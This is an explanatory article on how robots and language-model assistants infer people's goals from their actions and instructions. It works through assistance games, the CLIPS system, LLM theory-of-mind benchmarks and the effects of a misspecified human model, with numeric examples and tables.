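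After the human's signal, a robot that knows the goal must also still be able to earn the team as many points as if it had known the goal from the start. The most the team can earn with either shape is 2 points. "Side" followed by "side" earns 2 points for A, and "up" followed by "side" earns 2 points for B, so this condition holds too.

In the proof, the robot knows the goal once the human acts, so the two can play the rest of the game as a fully informed team. No pair of strategies can do better than a team that was informed from the start, so their pair is optimal. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the new pair could not earn more reward than an optimal one.

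The office-supply game fails both conditions. The person can make only three things, which isn't enough to identify every value of θ, and she gives up 0.02 by making a mixed pair when θ is 0.49. The example of the woman on the path also fails the second condition, because drifting left takes her half a step more than walking straight to the café would if the robot already knew where she was going.

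Lazarski and Fisac turn the proof into an algorithm that calculates the pedagogic human's values and checks both conditions. It then either returns the list of signals or reports that the game doesn't qualify. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. With 10 goals and 4 actions for each player, the product is 160, and doubling the number of goals doubles it. The direct method for a general assistance game of this size would have to process more than four million combinations at a single step.

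### Signals that fade

The pedagogic human signals only because she thinks the literal robot might respond to her. If *b* is 0.2 and she imagines a literal robot that always picks the action it thinks best, she expects it to build B whatever she does. "Side" and "up" then have the same value for her, whether she wants A or B, so the pragmatic robot learns nothing from her choice.

This happens gradually. Raising the imagined robot's β from 1 to 5 lowers the probability that it copies "side" from 0.34 to 0.03, and the difference between the values of "side" and "up" shrinks to about 0.07 points for both goals. A human with a β of 5 then chooses "side" 59% of the time for A and 41% for B. After "side", the pragmatic robot gives A a probability of 0.26, lower than the literal robot's 0.33. The human's β would have to be about 20 for the pragmatic robot to consider A as likely as B.

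An imagined robot that is too random also causes problems. If it ignores the person completely, she has no reason to prefer "up" even if she wants B, and the pragmatic robot's belief falls back to the ceiling of 0.33.

The theorem avoids this problem by having the human become reliable much faster than the imagined robot becomes decisive. In this example, her β has to grow faster than *e* raised to two-thirds of the robot's β. A perfectly reliable human acts on any difference in value, however small, but a real person probably wouldn't notice a difference of 0.07 points. The designer can pick a moderate β for the imagined robot, since the real one always takes the action it considers best. But people may not imagine a robot that is indecisive to the same degree, and Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulations of the block game.

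The two conditions are also hard to meet in larger games. Each goal needs at least one signal of its own, so a game with more goals than human actions cannot meet them. If one action is the best signal for several goals, the robot can rule out the other goals but still has to choose among these. Such cases would need a procedure with several steps, which Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work.

### Teachers and learners that train themselves

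Another way to deal with many goals is to let agents learn to be clear, without calculating an equilibrium. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani did this in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), using two simulated robot arms that arranged three coloured blocks. There were 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to put blue next to green. Moving green over to blue makes the goal clear, but moving blue over to green leaves it unclear because blue also ends up near red.

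The researchers first trained a teacher to reach every goal. One version got an extra reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. In 500 situations where two goals could easily look alike, this teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% without the extra reward.

A learner then watched demonstrations, guessed the goal of each one and found out whether the guess was right. It also practised by itself, and one version got the same kind of extra reward for recognising its own goals. The table shows how well the learners did with 100 demonstrations per goal.

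| Teacher and learner | Inferred the goal correctly | Could reach the goal | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the extra reward | 31% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Only the teacher has it | 50% | 63% | 0.31 |
| Only the learner has it | 61% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Both have it | 69% | 89% | 0.62 |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the product was 0.70 without either extra reward and 0.82 with both, so clarity matters most when there are few demonstrations.

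Changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found when people watched recordings of the coloured tiles. But unlike the pragmatic observers in the earlier models, this learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't infer why the teacher chose a particular demonstration. The teacher has no model of the learner either. The extra reward changes how the learner itself behaves, and the learner then uses its own behaviour to interpret what the teacher is doing.

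### Learning to assist real people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem and tested the result with people. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building area has 1,100 positions and there are ten types of block, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. There are just over 20,000 possible actions, far too few for each goal to be signalled by a different one.

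An assistant trained by ordinary trial and error learned to build almost nothing, because wrong blocks lost points and it hadn't yet learned to tell which blocks were right. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. Their system uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions to estimate how well each would turn out.

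The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried one that approximately followed the softmax rule, but it built too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes while real people completed 25%. Simulated people that only imitated recordings were too slow, completing about 9%. Combining imitation with some planning gave the best results, with 26% completed. The recordings came from only five people, who built alone half the time and with an experienced human assistant the other half.

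The assistant learns the best response to this one simulated person instead of solving for an equilibrium. It can therefore learn people's ways of signalling only to the extent that the simulated person reproduces them.

In the final study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone.

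Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the others itself. It took the broken blocks as evidence about the whole wall. This may work even if the person was only tidying up, so it doesn't show that people were deliberately teaching the assistant.

### Robots that prompt people to reveal their goals

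In all these games the robot interprets whatever the person happens to do, but a robot can also act so that the person's next ordinary action will be informative about their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) defines a critical decision point as a situation in which people with different goals would act differently. The woman going to the café or the library reaches one at the junction, but not before it, because she would take the same path there either way.

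To find such points, the robot predicts the probability of each action for each goal and adds up the differences between every pair of goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

*D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If everyone would do the same thing whatever their goal, *M* is zero. In cooking, the prediction also accounts for what the players have already done.

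Suppose a person is making either salad or stew, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot fetches the last ingredient that both recipes need, because putting an ingredient in the bowl or the pan would risk guessing wrong. With nothing left to fetch, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the goal. When the robot plans a few moves ahead, it weighs whether its actions will be useful for many recipes and how much it expects to learn.

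Ghose and colleagues tested this with 30 recipes and simulated people. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average with no unnecessary actions. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that tried to learn as much as possible about the goal and 11.0 for one that mainly acted on its current best guess. A version that looked for critical decision points but ignored the earlier steps added 9.5.

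The method doesn't require the person to cooperate. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot drove the hider towards places where the escape routes split, then kept out of sight to see which one the hider took. In trials with real robots, it caught the hider after 27 time steps on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that just chased the hider took 24 steps longer.

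One of the researchers controlled the hider in these trials, and a researcher also played the human cook when the team tried the kitchen task with a real robot, so the team hasn't tested the method with people who don't know how it works. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their minds, and that the robot has a complete list of possible goals and knows how people pursue each one. The players take turns and must act on every turn, which rules out the signal that worked in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, where the robot could infer from the human's inaction that she wanted soup.

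## Adding instructions and language models

The robot would have much less to infer if the woman on the path called out that she was going to the café. People often say less because they expect the listener to see what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a companion to hold "that door". She could mean either the door she has just walked past or the one she is heading for, but it is usually obvious which.

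### Multiplying two likelihoods

To use both kinds of evidence, the observer asks how likely a person with each goal would have been to do *a* and to say *u*:

$$P(g \mid a,u) \propto P(g)\,P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid g)$$

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed. If an observer already knew the goal, hearing what the person said would not help predict how they will move. This assumption can fail because someone who has just called out "café" may stop bothering to drift left. It can also fail when someone misremembers which key opens a door. They may ask for the wrong key and walk to the wrong place, and the observer then counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. The assumption is safer if words and actions both depend on a detailed plan, because the plan can include the mistaken belief.

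Suppose a woman in a corridor says "hand me the key" to a robot. The storeroom and the kitchen are on the left, and the workshop is on the right. The kitchen is open, but the storeroom and the workshop are locked, and each has its own key. Before she speaks, the three rooms are equally likely destinations. Someone going to either locked room would say this with probability 0.3, and someone going to the kitchen with probability 0.01. The woman then steps left, which has probability 0.73 if she wants the storeroom or the kitchen and 0.27 if she wants the workshop.

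| Evidence | Storeroom | Workshop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| One step only | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Words and one step | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Words and two steps | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The words nearly rule out the kitchen, and her movement then favours one locked room over the other. With only the words or only the movement, the robot would still have two likely rooms to choose between.

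### What people infer from both

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people combine the evidence in this way. Participants watched a human and a robot work together in a maze to get one of four coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key opened one door of the same colour. Half of the 120 participants also read an instruction that the human gave the robot at the start.

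In one maze, the human asked the robot to unlock the blue door. She could have reached the green gem without help, and the red gem was closer to a red door. Participants and the model therefore both favoured the yellow and blue gems before anyone had moved. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal over all 20 scenes.

| | Before any movement | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
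| People who read the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People who saw only movements | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model with only movements | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped most at the beginning, when a robot has to decide how to help. By the end, the movements had revealed the goal anyway.

The model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. A model that ignored the instructions still had a correlation of 0.87 with people who had read them, so the high figures partly reflect the many moments when movement alone was enough to infer the intention. The researchers also chose the model's level of randomness to fit these data, although other settings fitted well too.

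### How CLIPS works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned this observer into an assistant called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). It plays an assistance game by assuming a particular model of the human and helping as well as it can under that model, rather than solving for an equilibrium.

In the model, the human makes a joint plan *π* for herself and the robot, as if they were one team that knew the goal. To get into the storeroom, for example, she might plan to walk to the door while the robot fetches the key. She does her part and expects the robot to do its part. This avoids the levels of reasoning in earlier models because she never considers what the robot believes. She follows the softmax rule, and CLIPS treats β as uncertain instead of fixing it. To save time, the planner calculates costs only around the team's current position.

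The human may also speak. The model looks ahead along her plan, keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and randomly picks a few of them as a command *c*. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to express that command in the words the robot heard. It first reads some examples of commands paired with sentences. It then gives each successive word a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. Several commands could have produced the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

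$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi)$$

Suppose a plan leads to the command to hand over a key half the time. If the language model gives "hand me the key" a probability of 0.2 given that command and almost zero given any other, the plan's likelihood is about 0.1. Long sentences have tiny probabilities, but this isn't a problem because only the comparison between plans matters.

CLIPS then updates its belief about the goal and the plan together:

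$$P(g,\pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g,\pi)\prod_{t} P(a_{H,t} \mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)$$

Here *u_t* can also be silence. The joint plan covers both partners, but the robot's own actions are deliberately left out of the product. If the robot counted them as evidence and had stood still because it didn't know what to do, it would conclude that the human has a goal that requires no help. An outside observer, like the participants in the 2023 study, can count both partners' actions.

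Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, where *C* is the cost of finishing the task from here under a given plan:

$$a_R^* = \arg\min_{a_R} \sum_{g,\pi} P(g,\pi \mid \text{evidence})\,C_{\pi}(s,a_H,a_R)$$

Suppose that in the corridor, bringing the wrong key wastes 10 steps and bringing both keys always takes 2 extra steps. After hearing the words, the robot expects bringing a single key to waste 4.9 steps, so it should bring both. After the woman's first step to the left, it expects bringing only the storeroom key to waste 2.6 steps, so bringing both is still better. After her second step, it expects this to waste only 1.2 steps, so it should bring only the storeroom key.

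This rule never makes the robot ask a question, because it evaluates each action as if the robot would learn the goal immediately afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest fixing this by planning over future beliefs.

The human in this model keeps her instructions short and useful but, unlike a pedagogic actor, doesn't choose her words or movements by working out which would best distinguish her goal from other possible goals.

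### Testing CLIPS

The main test used 30 problems in the same kind of maze. In each one, the human took some steps and gave one instruction, and the robot had to infer the goal and help. One hundred people judged 15 problems each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only movements. They also tested a literal assistant, which carries out the instruction as efficiently as possible without considering the goal, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

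| | Probability of the true goal | Share of chosen help that was optimal | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | not tested | not applicable |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal assistant | not applicable | 0.65 | 1.55 | not applicable |
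| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not tested | 0.10 |

In one problem, the human asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem. The literal assistants didn't account for this, while CLIPS fetched both. In another, she asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS still couldn't determine which gem she wanted, so it unlocked the door that led to both of the likely ones.

CLIPS also did best in 25 simulated household tasks. For example, when the human put three plates on a table and asked for forks and knives, the robot had to work out that she wanted three of each. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 on average, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from movements alone.

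The comparison of plan lengths favours CLIPS because the simulated human followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, unless the robot was clearly not doing its part. Real people may divide the work differently. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation, while people saw all of it, which may partly explain GPT-4V's poor score. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and plan, which is feasible with four gems but not with thousands of goals.

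### Letting a language model suggest the goals

In CLIPS, the language model only handles wording. The researchers supplied the list of goals, the rules of the maze and the kinds of action worth mentioning. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), the language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

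In one test, a person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. This suggests that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. This was one of 20 hypotheses GPT-4o had written, and the combined method gave it a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when answering directly, less than the 5% it would get from an even split, and 12% when reasoning step by step.

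In a further comparison across seven language models, having code instead of the language model do the final calculation made no difference for GPT-4o but helped two of the smaller models considerably. That part of the benefit comes from better arithmetic, and it may disappear as language models improve.

The method can also discount actions that reveal little. In another test, a character called Alice ate four meals but could act on her tastes only once, when she chose Thai food. Illness or a lack of options determined what she ate at the other meals. The combined method gave a probability of 0.37 to the two hypotheses that matched her tastes, compared with 0.05 when the language model answered directly. The direct answer mostly favoured plain or comfort food.

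On a set of questions about people searching for objects in a flat, the combined method using GPT-4 got 67.5% right, while GPT-4 alone got 34% and people got 74%. When the person searching had a false belief, the combined method got only 46.6% right, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and that evaluating many hypotheses takes a lot of computation.

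A robot with an open list of goals can ask about them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking assistant that hears a vague preference, such as "something healthy", and watches what the person does. A language model keeps a changing list of possible dishes and scores how well each one fits. The robot asks a question when

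$$H(g) > C_q \log n$$

where *H(g)* is its uncertainty about the goal, measured as entropy, *n* is the number of dishes on the list, and *C_q* is the cost of interrupting. The cost is high just after a question and then falls. Since log *n* is the greatest possible uncertainty with *n* goals, the rule compares the cost with the share of that maximum that remains. In the corridor, the share is 0.70 after the words, 0.62 after one step and 0.44 after two. If interrupting costs 0.5, the robot should immediately ask which key the woman means, but it no longer needs to ask once she has taken two steps.

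The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. Without questions, the assistant made 4.9 mistakes per session, compared with 11.8 for a method that used only actions and 13.4 for one that used only dialogue. Yet its best guess was right 57.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the dialogue method's (56.7%). It probably made fewer mistakes because it planned ahead and could choose actions that suited several likely dishes. With about two questions per session and a larger language model, it made 3.1 mistakes and its best guess was right 79% of the time.

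The researchers tried the system with a real robot and people only three times. The large test used simulated cooks who never made mistakes or changed their minds, so it doesn't show how the assistant handles either.

### Letting a language model write the whole model

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the model of the situation as well. It turns a description into code for the rules of the environment and for what the person might want, believe or prefer to avoid. It also converts pictures of the scene into symbols, one grid square at a time. A standard inverse planning program then does the inference.

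The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small language model, to write the code. They compared the full system with a version in which Gemini wrote the same kind of model but answered without the planning program. They also tested o3, a larger OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The table shows correlations with people's average judgements.

| What people judged | Full system | Written model without the planning program | o3 alone |
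|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food preferences | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of packages to an astronaut | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of crossing each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gem wanted, ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gem wanted, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gem wanted, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gem wanted, keys for other colours | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
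| Gem wanted by a human–robot team | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Writing down a good description of the problem was not enough for a small language model, which also needed the planning program. Results for o3 were mixed, since it matched or slightly exceeded the full system on four of the nine judgements.

In one maze, o3 misjudged the effect of reusable keys. The player walked towards a distant blue key. If each key works once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have gone to the closer keys. If keys can be reused, the distant key opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people judged the two gems about equally likely. The full system made the same adjustment, but o3 judged the gems about equally likely when each key worked once and favoured gem B when keys could be reused.

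The system has so far worked only in simple grids with clearly stated rules. The researchers had to spell out things that people take for granted, such as the fact that nobody can walk through buildings. Gemini also made errors when writing the models, so the system had to keep trying until one ran.

### Using a language model alone

A language model can also replace the calculation altogether. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested this with an agent called Tomcat and a task they call instruction inference. They adapted mazes from the CLIPS study into 20 scenarios, 8 with clear instructions, 6 with incomplete ones and 6 with ambiguous ones. The agent had to identify the gem a simulated human wanted and plan how to help. Fifty-two students did ten scenarios each.

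| | Identified the goal, two example problems | Identified the goal, seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | not tested |

GPT-4o's 85% is five points above people's score, a difference of only one scenario out of 20. The comparison is also uneven, because people had only the two example problems, while GPT-4o's prompt had seven examples with the reasoning behind each answer, plus extra rules, including an instruction to infer which gem the human wanted. Still, good examples evidently made up for much of what GPT-4o lacked.

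The scenario people found hardest had two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. The human asked for a red key while walking towards a blue key. The robot should have fetched the accessible red key so that she could open both doors, but only 56% of participants identified her goal. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 identified it when given the seven worked examples.

Language models have improved since these tests. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4. They gave each model part of a plan and a list of possible goals (about 14 on average). They compared the models with a symbolic method that works out which steps every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have already happened. The table shows how often the true goal was among those rated most likely.

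| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-4o did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it, so it apparently relied on which goals seemed plausible in general. GPT-5.4 used the evidence, but less well than GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. The high scores with little evidence are inflated because ties counted as correct. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B named about five goals as equally likely, while the symbolic method named 1.3. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't improve them.

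Current models do very well on other tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 had to plan actions that would give others particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. This is close to what a pedagogic actor does, although some of the beliefs were false. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and did better than people, but changes of context affected it more.

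*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that o3 and a smaller OpenAI reasoning model did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when pushed to reason for longer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning.

A language model may also lack the biases people have when they judge what someone else believes. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely someone who doesn't know is to look there. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in GPT-5, which was almost 100% certain that the person would look where the object used to be. This is an advantage for a robot that needs to infer what someone believes. But a robot that plans its movements so that people will understand them has to predict people's judgements,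 including their errors.

### What an explicit model still adds

The two latest comparisons leave open how much an explicit model would help the strongest language models. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, up to GPT-5, on 400 household scenes in which a person acts and then makes a vague request. One method made the language model infer the person's goal before planning what to do. The other added computer-generated stories and pictures of the scene. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference. The language model's ability and the type of ambiguity mattered more. Neither method used a Bayesian calculation, so the study can't show whether one would have helped.

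In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian approach. A small version of GPT-5.4 predicted what a person would do under each goal and compared this with what they did. The robot then used the comparison to update its belief about the person's goal. People building a structure with this robot needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't infer their goal. This is weak evidence, because only five people took part and the robot updated its belief only twice per task.

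People can inspect and change the assumptions of an explicit model, which is its clearest advantage. A designer can see which goals CLIPS includes, the cost assigned to each action and how reliable the person is assumed to be. Probabilities are also useful for choosing how to help. In the corridor, the robot should bring both keys until the probabilities make it fairly clear which one the woman needs. A language model can state probabilities too, but someone has to check whether they change appropriately with the evidence.

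Some of this transparency disappears when a language model supplies the likelihoods. In CLIPS, β still describes how reliably the person acts, and the language model supplies only the likelihood of the wording. In Gelpí and colleagues' method, the assumption about reliability is implicit in the language model's estimates, and language models tend to overestimate how rational people are.

Explicit models take more work to build and can be slow to run. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes prompting a language model as the faster approach. But Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot, which relied on many calls to a language model, took 12 to 14 seconds per step.

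An explicit model can also give precise probabilities that are wrong. Ying and colleagues noticed that their 2023 model could produce wrong inferences about a person who stood still for a few extra steps, because it was built on the assumption that everyone keeps working towards the goal. The designer can trace the error to this assumption and include pauses in the model of ordinary behaviour.

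## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong

In Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the pragmatic robot inferred from the human's waiting that she wanted soup, but a real cook might wait because her phone rang. Researchers use the term misspecification for a mismatch between the observer's model of a person and the person's actual behaviour. The model can be wrong about whether she is signalling, which goals she might have, how reliably she acts on them, what her signals mean, or whether she is honest.

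### When the person was not signalling

A robot can misread a literal person by looking for a message in her actions, or misread a pedagogic person by taking her actions at face value. Milli and Dragan proved that a pragmatic robot paired with a literal person never earns more than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person. The proof covers any game in which the two share a payoff *U*, which could be points or the accuracy of the robot's inference. If *H*₀ is the literal person, *H*₁ the pedagogic person, *R*₀ the literal robot and *R*₁ the pragmatic robot, then

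$$U(H_0,R_1)\;\le\;U(H_0,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. The literal robot is the best possible response to the literal person, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with her.
2. The pedagogic person chooses her actions with the literal robot in mind, so she does at least as well with it as the literal person does.
3. The pragmatic robot is the best possible response to the pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with her.

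The second line requires only that the person do at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. She doesn't have to be fully rational.

In the park, a pragmatic robot that sees a literal person on the pavement infers a 1/5 chance that the grass is open, when the correct chance is 1/3. Suppose the robot earns 3 points for using the grass if it is open and loses 1 point if it is off limits. Based on the correct chance, using the grass would gain the robot 1/3 of a point on average. But the pragmatic robot expects to lose 1/5 of a point, so it stays on the pavement and misses the gain.

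Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on Ho and colleagues' recordings of people crossing coloured tiles. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot each guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied, using the settings that best matched the recordings. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, which the theorem doesn't predict. This difference was not statistically significant, so the test shows no benefit from pragmatic reading, but no clear disadvantage either.

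The pragmatic robot did outperform the literal one when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model. One difference is that some people told to teach seem not to have done so. Only 70% of them fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, whereas 90% of the people just doing the task fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan made their simulated teachers pedagogic only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

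Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more realistic model of teachers, in which people switch between literal and pedagogic behaviour from step to step. An even mix of the two predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but it didn't improve the pragmatic robot's guesses.

### Better predictions but worse inferences

A model can predict people's actions better than another model and still be worse for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a set of nine observations, which could be nine walks to the café or the library:

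| | Left side of the path | Middle | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the café | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Walks to the library | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In two models, people going to the café keep left with probability 2/3 and to the middle with probability 1/3. In model 1, people going to the library keep to the middle with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. Model 2 swaps these two probabilities. Model 1 matches the walks to the library exactly, and the nine walks are four times as probable under model 1 as under model 2.

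To compare the models' inferences, an observer starts with equal priors and multiplies together the probabilities that each model gives to the true destinations. Both models are certain about walks on the left or right, so only the three walks in the middle matter. Model 1 gives each destination a probability of 1/2, which makes the product (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives the library 2/3 and the café 1/3. Two of the three walks went to the library, so its product is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers the destinations better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, which would reverse the result.)

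Model 2 scores higher because its error compensates for an error in the observer's priors, which were equal even though six of the nine walks went to the library. If the observer starts by giving the library a probability of 2/3, model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128). Correcting one part of a model can therefore make inferences worse if another part is still wrong. Designers should check how often a robot infers the right goal as well as how well it predicts actions.

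### What each misreading loses in the block game

Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, whether or not the model of the person is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. Their block game, in which a literal robot could ignore everything the human did, can be used to compare the two arguments. Neither paper makes this comparison. The calculation here assumes that both players are fully rational and that the robot correctly believes 20% of people want shape A and the rest want B.

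The literal robot always completes B. It earns 2 points with people who want B and nothing with people who want A, for an average of 1.6 whether or not people signal. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. If people signal, they always get the shape they want, and the average is 2 points. If they don't signal, people who want A still get it, because they have to place their block at the side. But half of those who want B also place their block at the side, and the robot then builds A. The average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

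The pragmatic robot therefore does better only if more than half of people signal. The answer changes with how many people want A:

| Share who want A | Literal robot, either kind of person | Pragmatic robot, person signals | Pragmatic robot, person doesn't signal | Share who must signal for the pragmatic robot to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | more than 78% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | more than 50% |
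| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | more than 14% |

The payoffs in every row follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, but a literal robot isn't always the better choice, because the theorem compares robots paired with different people, while a designer can choose only the robot. When 30% want A, reading a literal person pragmatically loses 0.1 points compared with reading her correctly, and reading a pedagogic person literally loses 0.6. A robot that treats both readings as possible and knows how many people signal would switch between the two behaviours at exactly the shares in the last column.

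The theorem also assumes that the rest of the robot's model is right. Suppose the robot believes that 20% of people want A, but 40% do. The literal robot earns 1.2 points on average, while the pragmatic robot earns 1.4 even if nobody signals. This supports Lazarski and Fisac's point about control, because a robot that responds to people can make up for a wrong prior. A designer who trusts the prior and expects few people to signal has good reason to choose the literal robot, but doubt about the prior is a reason to choose the pragmatic one.

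Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach rather than better at interpreting teaching. A person who knows how a simple robot learns can work out what to show it.

### When people are less reliable than the robot assumes

Suppose the robot on the path assumes a β of 2, but the woman's β is 0.5. When she turns left at the junction, the robot gives the café a probability of 0.98, when it should be 0.73. Over many such turns, the robot would be wrong 27% of the time rather than the 2% it predicts. A designer can detect this by checking how often the robot is right when it is nearly certain. If the assumed β is too low, the robot is right more often than it predicts, and it waits too long before helping.

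The robot can also learn β while it watches, as CLIPS does. Suppose it considers values of 0.5 and 2 equally likely, and the woman makes one turn that favours the café and then an equally informative one that favours the library. Someone with a β of 2 would hardly ever do this, so the probability that her β is 0.5 rises to 0.92.

Adjusting β doesn't help much if the person's mistakes follow a pattern. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who can plan only a few steps ahead. She goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond her planning range. A robot that uses the softmax rule concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one, and it becomes more certain of this each time she makes the same choice.

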